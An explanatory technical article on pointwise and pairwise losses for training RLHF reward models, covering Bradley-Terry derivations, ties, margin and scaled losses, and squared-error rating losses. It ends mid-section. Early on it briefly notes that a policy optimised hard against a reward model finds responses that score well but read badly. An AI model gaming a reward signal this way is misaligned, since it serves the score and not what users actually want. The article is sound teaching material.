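# Pointwise and pairwise losses for training reward models on human preference labels

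## What a reward model is and what it is trained on

A reward model is a neural network that learns from human judgements to score a language model's responses. It takes a prompt (the text a user sends) and a response (the text the language model returns) and outputs a single number, which should be higher the better people would like the response. Developers use this number in place of a person's judgement, either to choose among several responses or to train the language model further so that its responses score higher. The second use is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

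Such a network is needed for tasks that people can judge but cannot write down as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Anyone can see whether it went well, but it is unclear how to compute success from the robot's sensors, and training on a crude substitute tends to produce a robot that scores well on the substitute but does the task badly. "A helpful answer" is no easier to define. Having a person grade every attempt would be impractical, because reinforcement learning works by trial and error and the systems Christiano and colleagues were considering needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They instead collected human judgements on less than 1% of what their agents did, fitted a network to those judgements, and used it to score the rest.

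### Its place in training

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard template for language models, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT. The team first fine-tuned GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, on answers that human contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the fine-tuned language model answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Human raters preferred the output of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

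The language model in that last step is the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning; it means a probability distribution over responses, given a prompt. The *reference policy* is a frozen copy of the model as it stood before the step began. It is there because a policy that chases a reward model's score hard enough will find responses that score well and read badly. To hold the policy back, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a *KL penalty* from the reward, so that the policy maximised the average of

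$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy has made some response ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy, that response carries a cost of $\beta \log 10$, or about $2.3\beta$. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, hence the name.

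A reward model is also useful even when no policy is trained on it. In *best-of-n*, a system samples $n$ responses to the same prompt, scores them with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the language model unchanged, but generation takes $n$ times as much compute.

### From text to one number

Most reward models are language models with the last part swapped out. A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and for each token it computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which represents that token in the light of everything before it. Ordinarily a final layer turns the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, developers remove that layer and attach a far smaller one, which multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a weight and adds up the products:

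$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) + b$$

Here $h(x,y)$ is the hidden state at the last token of the response, and $w$ and $b$ are the weights and constant of the new linear layer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this as the default design. The last token (often a special end-of-text marker) is the natural choice because the network processes text from left to right, so only the hidden state at that token can depend on the whole prompt and the whole response.

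With a hidden state of 4,096 entries, the new layer has 4,097 parameters, compared with billions in the rest of the model. Training normally adjusts all of them, but the model can already handle language at the start, so it only has to learn from the human labels which responses people like. Ouyang and colleagues started from their supervised model. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save computation and partly because reward-model training at the larger size could be unstable. According to Lambert, the usual practice is to train for a single pass over the data, because further passes overfit.

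A *scalar reward model* scores one response at a time. To compare two responses, developers run it once on the prompt with each response, so neither score depends on the other response. They can train the model with either a pairwise or a pointwise loss. A loss measures how badly the model's output fits the labels, and training reduces it. The choice of loss affects how training corrects the model's scores, but not the network's architecture.

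### The training tuple

The data are a list of records, called *training tuples*, which come in two basic forms. An example prompt might be "Why do we have leap years?", with two responses. Response A is "The Earth needs about 365 days and 6 hours to go round the Sun, so every fourth year we add a day to use up the spare hours." Response B is "Leap years have 366 days and usually come every four years." Response B is true but does not answer the question.

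A labeller who sees both responses and picks A produces a *comparison label*, and the record is

- (leap-year prompt, response A, response B, A is better).

A labeller who sees the responses singly and grades each from 1 to 5 produces *absolute labels*, one to a record:

- (leap-year prompt, response A, 4)
- (leap-year prompt, response B, 2)

In principle, a pair of ratings contains more information than a preference. If A is rated 4 and B is rated 2, we can infer that A won, but "A is better" is compatible with ratings of 4 and 2, 5 and 4, or 2 and 1. Lambert points out that the winning response need not be correct, only better than the alternative shown. If both responses had wrongly attributed leap years to the Moon, the labeller might still have picked the clearer one, and the record would have had the same form. The value of the extra information in ratings depends on labellers meaning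 the same thing by a 4.

Most teams train on comparisons and keep any ratings they collect as supplementary information. InstructGPT's labelling form, for example, included an overall quality score from 1 to 7, but the reward model's loss used only the rankings. Ratings are easy to convert into comparisons. One common method, which Lambert describes for the UltraFeedback dataset, pairs the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. A developer can also convert a comparison into scores by marking the winner 1 and the loser 0, but those scores contain no more information than the comparison.

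Real labelling interfaces offer more than a bare choice, and most of what they add fits into one of the two forms.

*Strength of preference.* In many interfaces, labellers mark how much better the winner is, for instance on a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". The result is an integer from 1 to 5, like a rating, but it is a comparison label because it describes how two responses compare. Developers usually keep only the direction of the preference. Meta also used the strength in Llama 2's reward-model loss, which set a larger margin between the two scores when the labeller's preference was stronger. Meta dropped this margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains from it at scale.

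*Ties.* Christiano and colleagues let people mark two video clips as equally good or as impossible to compare. They discarded the incomparable pairs and recorded each tie as half a vote for each clip, which pulls the two scores together during training. *PrefMoE* (2026), a paper on robot learning, still uses this convention, with labels of 0, 1 or 0.5. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) instead gives ties their own probability in the statistical model. A scale with an even number of points, such as the eight-point scale in some early language-model work, avoids the problem because it has no midpoint.

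A ranking of $K$ responses implies $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine responses at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. Each response appears in $K-1$ of these pairs, and when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step prevented the overfitting. It also took less computation, because the network had to process each response only once.

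A user of a deployed chatbot normally sees one response, so a thumbs-up vote on it is an absolute label with two possible values, as in (leap-year prompt, response A, thumbs up). Such votes are plentiful and inexpensive to collect, but hard to interpret. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team fitted classifiers that predict whether a user will give a thumbs-up, or will continue the conversation within ten minutes. In the thumbs-up classifier, every response without a thumbs-up counts as a zero, even if the user was content with it. The team found these signals noisy even after extensive filtering, and relied mainly on comparisons by trained annotators.

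### Where the method came from

Methods for estimating a scale from people's choices are much older than language models. In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that each item in a comparison produces an impression of varying strength, and that people pick the item that strikes them more strongly at that moment. His method estimates how far apart two items are on a scale from how often one beats the other, even for qualities without a physical unit, such as the seriousness of crimes. In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler model, in which each item has a positive strength and its probability of winning a comparison is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. In the closely related Elo rating system used in chess, the difference in points between two players predicts how often one will beat the other.

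The terms "pointwise" and "pairwise" come from learning-to-rank, a branch of machine learning that took shape around web search in the 2000s. Its task is to order documents by their relevance to a query. A pointwise method trains a model to predict the relevance grade of each document by itself. A pairwise method trains it on which of two documents should come first, and a listwise method uses the whole ordering. In that field the terms described how training used the labels, so a pairwise method could still produce a model that scored documents one by one, and many did.

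Christiano and colleagues combined the Bradley-Terry model with deep reinforcement learning in 2017. Their labellers compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and typically took three to five seconds to choose. With between half an hour and five hours of human time per task, the agents learned most of the tasks without receiving the true score. Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to language models in 2019, training them to continue text in a given style and to summarise. Stiennon and colleagues studied summarisation on a larger scale in 2020. In their study, the difference between the reward model's scores for two summaries represented the log-odds that a labeller would prefer one to the other. InstructGPT extended the method to user requests in general in 2022.

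In 2026, reward models trained on human preferences are used alongside two other sources of reward. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes automatic checkers, such as unit tests for code or a known final answer in mathematics, and rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that a language model applies to a response. Learned preferences still matter where no answer key exists and quality is partly a matter of taste, as in Meta's chat products. Little of the preference data is public, and Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and an account of how its makers collected them.

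### Three meanings of "pointwise" and "pairwise"

Reward modelling took the terms "pointwise" and "pairwise" from learning-to-rank. They now have three senses, and papers rarely specify which one applies.

"Pointwise" and "pairwise" can describe the label, the loss, or the model's input. A pointwise label is a rating of one response, and a pairwise label is a choice between two. In learning-to-rank, the terms described the loss. A pointwise loss compares each score with its own target, such as the rating, while a pairwise loss depends on the two responses' scores only through their difference. When the terms describe the input, a scalar reward model is pointwise because it takes one response at a time, and a *joint comparison model* is pairwise because it takes both together and outputs a judgment on the pair.

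A reward model called "pointwise" may be trained with a pairwise loss, as in CharacterFlywheel. Nie and colleagues train two preference models on comparison labels and call one pointwise and the other pairwise. The "pointwise" model scores each response separately, but the loss the paper gives for it is the standard Bradley-Terry loss, a function of the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. In the older usage, that is a pairwise loss. The "pairwise" model reads both responses and classifies which is better. It doesn't score either response separately, so its loss can't use a difference of scores. Because the "pointwise" model guides Meta's reinforcement learning, a reader who goes by the names alone could wrongly conclude that Meta trains its chatbots with a reward model fitted by a pointwise loss.

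| Model | Label | Loss | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's reward model | rankings, split into comparisons | pairwise | one response |
| CharacterFlywheel's "pointwise" model | comparisons | pairwise | one response |
| CharacterFlywheel's "pairwise" model | comparisons | classification of the pair | both responses |
| CharacterFlywheel's thumbs-up model | votes on single responses | pointwise | one response |

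Like Meta's team, Liu and colleagues define "pointwise" and "pairwise" by the model's output. A pointwise model scores each candidate independently, and a pairwise model picks the preferred one. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction without using either word. It separates classifiers that model the preference for a single response from "custom" classifiers, some of which take a pair as input. The clearest wording is in *Robometer* (2026), which introduces a reward model for robot videos. It describes the Bradley-Terry approach as one that computes a separate score for each video and "only couples them through the loss". This is a scalar reward model with a pairwise loss, which is the most common combination in RLHF and the one that the two names describe least clearly.

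## The pairwise loss

The standard pairwise loss comes from a statistical model of how a labeller chooses between two responses. The early RLHF papers used that model with little discussion of its assumptions. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) states them explicitly.

### From a hidden utility to a loss

Suppose that every response to a prompt has a true utility, a fixed number that nobody can observe. Labellers perceive it with some error. A labeller's impression of response A is $u_A + \varepsilon_A$, where $u_A$ is the utility and $\varepsilon_A$ is noise from her own tastes and attention. Her impression of response B is $u_B + \varepsilon_B$. She picks the response that impresses her more, so she picks A whenever

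$$\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A < u_A - u_B$$

How often this happens depends on the distribution of the noise difference on the left. The Bradley-Terry model follows if that difference has the standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the Gaussian. The chance that a logistic variable falls below $t$ is $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, so

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(u_A - u_B)$$

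This is the 1952 formula in another notation. If each response has strength $e^u$, A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths gives the same number. Sun and colleagues also work out that the noise on a single response could follow a Gumbel distribution (the skewed curve hydrologists use for a year's highest flood), with the same scale for every response.

In training, the reward model's score stands in for the unknown utility. Write $\Delta$ for the *reward gap*, here the score of the response the labeller chose minus the score of the one she rejected. The model then gives her label the probability $\sigma(\Delta)$, and training looks for the parameters that make the whole set of labels most probable. If the labels are independent, their joint probability is a product and its logarithm is a sum. Flipping the sign turns this into something to minimise, and each record contributes

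$$L(\Delta) = -\log \sigma(\Delta) = \log(1 + e^{-\Delta})$$

Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook, that both forms appear in papers and code. He adds that the logarithm must be taken before averaging. Predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 for two labels have the same average as 0.5 and 0.5, but they give the two labels a much lower joint probability (0.09 against 0.25).

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the main assumptions behind the derivation and notes that real data often violate them.

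- *A single utility.* Accuracy, tone, length and everything else that matters must collapse into one number, which all labellers share apart from noise.
- *Transitivity.* If most people prefer A to B and B to C, most must prefer A to C. The model is stricter than that, because gaps add up. If 80% prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, the odds are 4 to 1 each time, which fixes the odds of A against C at 16 to 1, or 94%.
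- *Noise of one scale.* If labellers were twice as erratic about poems as about arithmetic, a utility difference of 2 would produce an 88% majority for arithmetic and only 73% for poems. The reward model would then learn half the gap for the poems.

The logistic curve is the least important of these choices. Thurstone's older model uses Gaussian noise, which replaces $\sigma$ with the Gaussian cumulative curve. With the same spread, the two curves are nearly the same near zero. At a gap of 1, the logistic gives A a 73% chance and the Gaussian 71%. They differ mainly in the tails. At a gap of 6, the worse response wins one comparison in 400 under the logistic, but only about one in 2,000 under the Gaussian. According to Sun and colleagues, the logistic became standard because it fitted data better and made the mathematics easier. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026)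 derives Bradley-Terry from a more general probabilistic model of reward by making particular assumptions about the distributions.

### What one training step does

Take the leap-year question, and suppose the model currently scores response A at 1.2 and response B at 0.7. The labeller chose A, so the gap is 0.5. The model gives her choice a probability of 0.622, and the loss is $-\ln 0.622 = 0.474$. Differentiating the loss shows how training will move the two scores:

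$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_{\text{chosen}}} = -(1 - \sigma(\Delta)), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_{\text{rejected}}} = 1 - \sigma(\Delta)$$

Gradient descent pushes A's score up and B's score down with equal strength. That strength is $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, the probability the model gave to B being preferred.

| Gap | Probability of the label | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
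| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

Most of the training signal therefore comes from pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order or scores almost equally. This is efficient when the labels are right, but a labelling mistake on an obvious pair has about as large an effect on the update as any label can, because it contradicts a confident prediction.

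Following the gradient one step further back, into the last layer of the network, gives the change in the weights $w$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = -(1-\sigma(\Delta))\,(h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}})$$

The pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so anything their hidden states have in common cancels, as does the layer's constant $b$. Adding the same number to the scores of all responses to a prompt therefore leaves the loss unchanged.

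Labellers disagree, and the loss handles disagreement in a precise way. If 100 people judge the leap-year pair and 80 prefer A, the average loss is

$$-0.8\log\sigma(\Delta) - 0.2\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to the gap $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta) - 0.8$, which is zero when $\Delta = \ln(0.8/0.2) = \ln 4$, or about 1.39. Below this value, the 80 votes contribute more to the gradient than the 20 dissenting votes, so training widens the gap. Above it, the dissenting votes contribute more and the gap narrows. The minimum loss any model can reach on this pair is about 0.50.

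So the ideal gap is the logarithm of the odds in the vote. It measures how lopsided the vote would be, which may differ from how much better one response is. If two responses were identical except for a typo in one, nearly everyone would pick the clean one, so the ideal gap would be large even though the improvement was trivial. The assumption of one noise scale rules out such cases, but it may not hold for real pairs of responses.

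### Learning from pairs that one person judged once

Bradley and Terry had in mind a few items and many comparisons. Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two language models, is close to that setting. Sun and colleagues cite a count of 130 models and more than 1.7 million votes, or over 26,000 comparisons per model on average, so estimating 130 scores is easy. In reward-model data, each response typically appears in only one pair, which one person judges, so $N$ responses come with $N/2$ comparisons. Estimating $N$ separate scores takes at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons.

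A reward model gets around the shortage because it does not estimate a separate score for each response. It computes every score from features of the text, using the same weights throughout. With the linear last layer, the probability of a label is

$$\sigma\big(w \cdot (h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

This is logistic regression in which the input is the difference between two feature vectors. Statisticians have fitted Bradley-Terry models this way since 1973, for example to predict a new sports team's results from information about its players. If labelers prefer direct answers to evasive ones across thousands of prompts, training raises the weight on the features that mark a direct answer. The model can then rank the two leap-year responses even if nobody compared them. In a language model the features are also trained, but the principle is the same.

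Sun and colleagues proved that, with this kind of learning, a neural network's predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows, and its scores approach the true rewards up to an additive constant. The proof assumes that the true reward is a sufficiently smooth function of a fixed set of features and that training gets the network close to the best achievable loss.

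The theorem shows that sparse comparisons can be enough in principle, but it is little help in estimating how many are needed. The main factor in the error bound shrinks with the sample size $n$ as $n^{-s/(s+d)}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $s$ reflects how well behaved the true reward is. With 4,096 features and $s = 4$, a thousandfold increase in data lowers that factor by less than 1%. Real reward models improve much faster, presumably because only a few directions among those features matter for preference. The bound is also weak for pairs in which one response is strongly preferred, because converting an error in probability into an error in the reward gap means dividing by roughly $p(1-p)$. The same error in probability therefore produces an error in the gap about 25 times larger at 99% than at 50%. Sun and colleagues conclude that labellers should compare responses fairly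 close in quality.

Which responses are compared matters as well as how many comparisons there are. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, identify two quantities that govern how quickly the model learns to rank. The first is the size of the true reward gaps between responses, since a moderate error will not reverse the ranking when the gap is large. The second, which they call connectivity, is how much of the disagreement between two candidate reward functions on the test responses would also appear in the training pairs, in the worst case. If none of it would, no number of labels of the same kind can settle which function is right.

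They tested this on real data by training a linear layer on top of a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. The test pairs came from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset, and were labeled by a stronger reward model. Training on UltraFeedback gave 82.2% accuracy. Training on SHP, a collection of Reddit answers, gave 78.4%, and two datasets that lean towards safety questions gave 74.0% and 74.8%. SHP had the smallest gaps of the four but the highest connectivity, which would explain why it beat the safety datasets. The broad pattern fits the theory, but four datasets are limited evidence, and the safety dataset with higher connectivity had lower accuracy than the other.

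### Rankings, ties and strengths of preference

When labellers rank $K$ responses, the simplest method is to apply the same loss to every pair and take the average, as Ouyang and colleagues did:

$$L = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log\sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}})$$

Dividing the loss by the number of pairs keeps a prompt with nine ranked responses (36 pairs) from counting six times as much as a prompt with four (6 pairs). All the pairs from one prompt are in the same batch element, so each response's score gets a single combined update, upward for the responses it beat and downward for those that beat it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar approach at Meta with shorter rankings. Annotators sometimes edited the response they had chosen to improve it, which gave a ranking of edited over chosen over rejected.

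Splitting a ranking into pairs treats them as independent judgements, which they are not. Someone who has ranked A over B and B over C cannot then put C over A. The Plackett-Luce model avoids this by treating the ranking as a series of choices: the best of all $K$ responses, then the best of those left, and so on. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of the matching order is

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^1+e^0} \times \frac{e^1}{e^1+e^0} = 0.665 \times 0.731 = 0.486$$

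For two responses this reduces to Bradley-Terry. Lambert mentions the Starling models as an early example that used this K-wise loss.

Ties need a loss that accepts labels between a win and a defeat. If $\mu$ is the first response's share of the vote, the loss becomes $-\mu\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-\mu)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is now the first score minus the second, and its gradient with respect to $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta)-\mu$. A tie has $\mu = 0.5$, so the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's report on a system that answers questions by browsing the web, describes this treatment of ties. Its labels recorded the strength of each preference on a scale from −1 to 1, but apart from ties, the reward model used only the sign.

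The alternative is to give ties a probability of their own. In the classic version, which Rao and Kupper published in 1967, a constant $k > 1$ sets how large a lead a response needs in order to win:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + k\,e^{r_B}} = \sigma(\Delta - \ln k)$$

The probability of a tie is whatever remains after the two win probabilities. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, uses a loss with explicit ties and sets $k = 5$. With that value, Rao and Kupper's formula gives two equally good videos a two-in-three chance of a tie, and a video needs a reward lead of $\ln 5$, about 1.6, to win half the time. The paper uses this loss because the plain loss often produces sizeable reward gaps between tied videos. Near-ties also become more common as a project goes on. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta reports that the share of "negligibly better or unsure" labels rose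 sharply as its chat model improved and annotators had to choose between two good answers.

Meta did not model these ties separately, but it did use the strength of the preference. Its margin loss subtracts a number $m$ from the gap before computing the loss:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m)$$

In the larger of the two versions Meta tested, $m$ was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, proposed a scaled loss that multiplies instead:

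$$L_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

A pair of strength 3 then counts exactly as if it appeared three times in the data. The two losses behave quite differently on such a pair:

| Gap | Margin loss | Its gradient weight | Scaled loss | Its gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4.018 | 0.982 | 3.940 | 2.193 |
| 0.5 | 2.579 | 0.924 | 1.422 | 1.133 |
| 3 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.146 | 0.142 |

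The scaled loss has a larger gradient than the margin loss while the model ranks the pair wrongly, and a smaller one once the order is clear. With a margin of 3, the margin loss still has half its maximum gradient when the gap reaches 3. The margin loss also changes what the gap means. If 80% of labellers call A much better and 20% call B much better, the scaled loss still has its minimum at $\ln 4$, or 1.39, because it multiplies the loss terms for both groups by the same number. With a margin of 3, the minimum moves to about 4.1.

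That shift helps explain why, in Meta's experiments, the margin pushed the reward model towards extreme scores that split into two clusters, more so with the larger margin. Meta warned that PPO can be sensitive to such a change in the distribution of rewards. The margin loss's win term has the same form as the one in Rao and Kupper's model, with $m = \ln k$, but the margin loss has no tie term to keep the scores close together.

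In Meta's ablation, the margin raised accuracy by about half a percentage point. Meta later dropped it because the gains diminished, not because it was found to do harm. Wang and colleagues found that their scaled loss gave higher accuracy than the plain or margin loss, though on a far smaller dataset of about 7,000 pairs.

### Gaps without a limit

The gap of $\ln 4$ depended on having 100 votes. With a single label per pair, the vote is 1 to 0, so the odds and the ideal gap are both infinite. The loss is 0.049 at a gap of 3 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10, and it keeps falling as the gap grows, without reaching a minimum.

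Shared features usually limit how large the gaps grow, because when similar pairs have conflicting labels, widening the gap on one raises the loss on another. This limit disappears when the model can order every training pair correctly, in which case statisticians call the data separable. Doubling all the weights in the last layer then lowers the loss on every pair, and doubling them again lowers it further. Large models reach this point easily. Wang and colleagues trained on 6,766 pairs with a base model whose hidden state has 8,192 entries. With more features than pairs, the last layer alone can in general fit any set of labels, including random ones.

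*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes what looks like the start of this process. On the pairs with the strongest preferences, the training loss fell faster than on the rest of the data, while the loss on held-out pairs rose. We would expect the held-out loss to rise if the model were becoming more confident without becoming more accurate.

Developers have several ways to keep gaps finite.

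*Early stopping*, usually after a single pass over the data, is the most common way to limit the reward gaps. It requires no extra computation, but the size of the gaps then depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on the labels.

*Regularisation* adds a penalty on large weights. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the penalty during training to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. In some tasks they also used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step.

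*Label smoothing* replaces the target of 1 with a lower value. With a target of 0.95, the ideal gap is $\ln 19$, or about 2.9. But this ideal gap is the same for every pair, however obvious the better response is. *Secrets of RLHF* reports that soft labels, which likewise avoid a target of exactly 1, kept the training loss on strong preferences from falling too quickly.

*A squared loss* on the gap, $(\Delta - c)^2$, sets a finite target $c$. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) describes this for IPO, a method that trains the policy directly from comparisons. In IPO, an infinite gap would mean giving the rejected response no probability. The best gap is $0.6c$ on an 80–20 vote and $c$ on a unanimous one. However, the loss also penalises gaps larger than $c$, even when the better response is far better.

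A fifth device looks similar but mainly reduces the effect of mistaken labels. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person has a 10% chance of answering at random, so the predicted probability becomes $0.9\,\sigma(\Delta) + 0.05$. They argued that people make some mistakes however obvious the answer is, whereas in the plain model the error rate falls to zero as the gap grows. On a unanimous label the ideal gap is still infinite, because the predicted probability keeps rising towards 0.95. But when a label contradicts the model by a gap of 5, the gradient weight drops from 0.99 in the plain model to 0.11. Christiano and colleagues did not explain the choice of 10%, and *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows how to learn the figure from the data instead.

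### When preferences do not fit on one scale

Munos and colleagues, whose work Sun and colleagues summarise, object that the Bradley-Terry model cannot represent intransitive preferences, and that maximising its scores may differ from producing the responses people prefer. More data will not correct the model's assumption that preferences are transitive. A group's preferences can be intransitive even if each member's are consistent. Suppose a third of labellers rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

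No set of scores can reproduce these preferences. If every pair appears equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same score, which is a reasonable summary. But if A and B appear together ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the best fit puts A on top, C in the middle and B at the bottom, even though people's preferences haven't changed. It then predicts that 57% of people prefer A to C, when 67% actually prefer C.

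Pukdee and colleagues prove the general result behind this example. Training finds the Bradley-Terry model whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones on average (in Kullback-Leibler divergence), with each pair weighted by how often it appears. They checked this by distorting synthetic preferences so that no scores could fit them exactly, while keeping the closest Bradley-Terry model the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores came close to that model whether or not the preferences had been distorted. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points on the undistorted preferences and 6.6 on the distorted ones. So when the Bradley-Terry assumption is wrong, training can still get close to the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model, but extra labels of the same kind will not remove the remaining error.

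They also give a condition that guarantees the Bradley-Terry model fits, which is that the chosen and rejected responses to a given prompt come from two independent sources. They suggest treating a strong departure from this condition as a warning sign, for instance when someone wrote the better response by editing the worse one, as with Llama 3's edited responses. The departure doesn't prove a poor fit, since preferences can fit the model without independence.

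A single score loses information when labellers disagree, even if their preferences don't form a cycle. If half the labellers strongly prefer a blunt answer and half strongly prefer a gentle one, the ideal gap is zero, the same as for two answers that nobody can tell apart. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) avoids this averaging by fitting a separate Bradley-Terry reward model to each user's comparisons. Each model then has to represent only one person's taste, but it also has only that person's labels to learn from. Joint comparison models instead give up the single score.

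Other researchers accept that the assumptions are false but argue that this matters less than it seems. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the Bradley-Terry model a "local approximation to a complex feedback process" that is useful because it gives a simple loss. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) notes that people who work on ranking often use the same loss without mentioning Bradley and Terry. They treat it simply as a smooth penalty for putting two items in the wrong order.

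Sun and colleagues defend this attitude by arguing that a reward model only has to get the order of responses right, because its job is to pick out better ones. Any increasing transformation of the true reward will therefore do. Whatever the exact shape of the noise, it is enough that labellers are right more often when the difference between two responses is larger. Meta's results fit this weaker assumption. Its helpfulness reward model matched 81% of the "significantly better" labels on its own test set but only 55% of the "negligibly better" ones, and annotators also agreed with one another more on the clearer pairs.

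This is a good answer to worries about the logistic curve, but not to the objection about cycles, because it still assumes one true order. Whether it is enough also depends on how the scores are used. Best-of-n needs only their order, but training with a KL penalty also depends on the size of each gap relative to $\beta$. Doubling every gap has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving $\beta$.

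## The pointwise losses

A pointwise loss gives every response a target of its own, so it can train a reward model on records that hold a single response. Write $t$ for the target and $\ell(r(x,y), t)$ for the loss on one record. In the last layer of the network, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial r}\,h(x,y), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial r}$$

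Terms that the two responses share cancel in the pairwise loss but not in a pointwise loss. The constant $b$ therefore receives a gradient, which gives the scores a definite zero. All the information about the prompt in the hidden state also affects the update, so the model has to learn which prompts attract high labels.

### Squared error on ratings

The simplest pointwise loss treats a rating as a number to predict:

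$$\ell = (r - t)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial r} = 2(r - t)$$

If the leap-year responses are rated 4 for A and 2 for B, and their current scores are 1.2 and 0.7, the losses are 7.84 and 1.69 and the gradients are −5.6 and −2.6. Training raises both scores because both are below their ratings, whereas the pairwise loss would have lowered B's. The gap still widens, because A's score is further below its rating. But squared error can also shrink a gap that has the right sign. If the model scored A at 7 and B at 2, training would lower A's score to 4.

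When several people rate the same response, squared error is lowest when the model predicts their average rating. Ratings of 5, 5 and 2 give a target of 4. Averaging only makes sense if the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, and raters may not use the scale that way. Squared error is also sensitive to rating mistakes. If someone mistakenly gives a 1 to a response that the model scores at 5, the gradient is 8, compared with 1 when the model's score is off by half a point. In the pairwise loss, the gradient weight of a wrong label never exceeds 1.

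NVIDIA has used this loss for several reward models. Wang, Dong and colleagues, in *HelpSteer2*, describe a dataset of 10,681 prompts with two responses each, whose annotators rated every response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The training method, SteerLM regression, gives the last layer five outputs and averages the squared errors:

$$\ell = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}(r_k - t_k)^2$$

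Best-of-n and reinforcement learning need a single score, so the team used a weighted sum of the five. For its 340-billion-parameter model, the weights were 0.3, 0.74, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33, in the order listed above. Each extra point of verbosity lowers a response's score by 0.33. A developer who wanted longer answers could change that weight without retraining the reward model, which isn't possible with a single-output model.

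The team chose the weights by searching for the combination that scored highest on RewardBench, a benchmark made of chosen and rejected responses. This pointwise reward model therefore did use comparisons, but only in its last step, and using helpfulness alone would have lowered the score by just one percentage point.

### Binary cross-entropy on good and bad labels

With only two labels, $s = 1$ for good and $s = 0$ for bad, the usual loss is binary cross-entropy:

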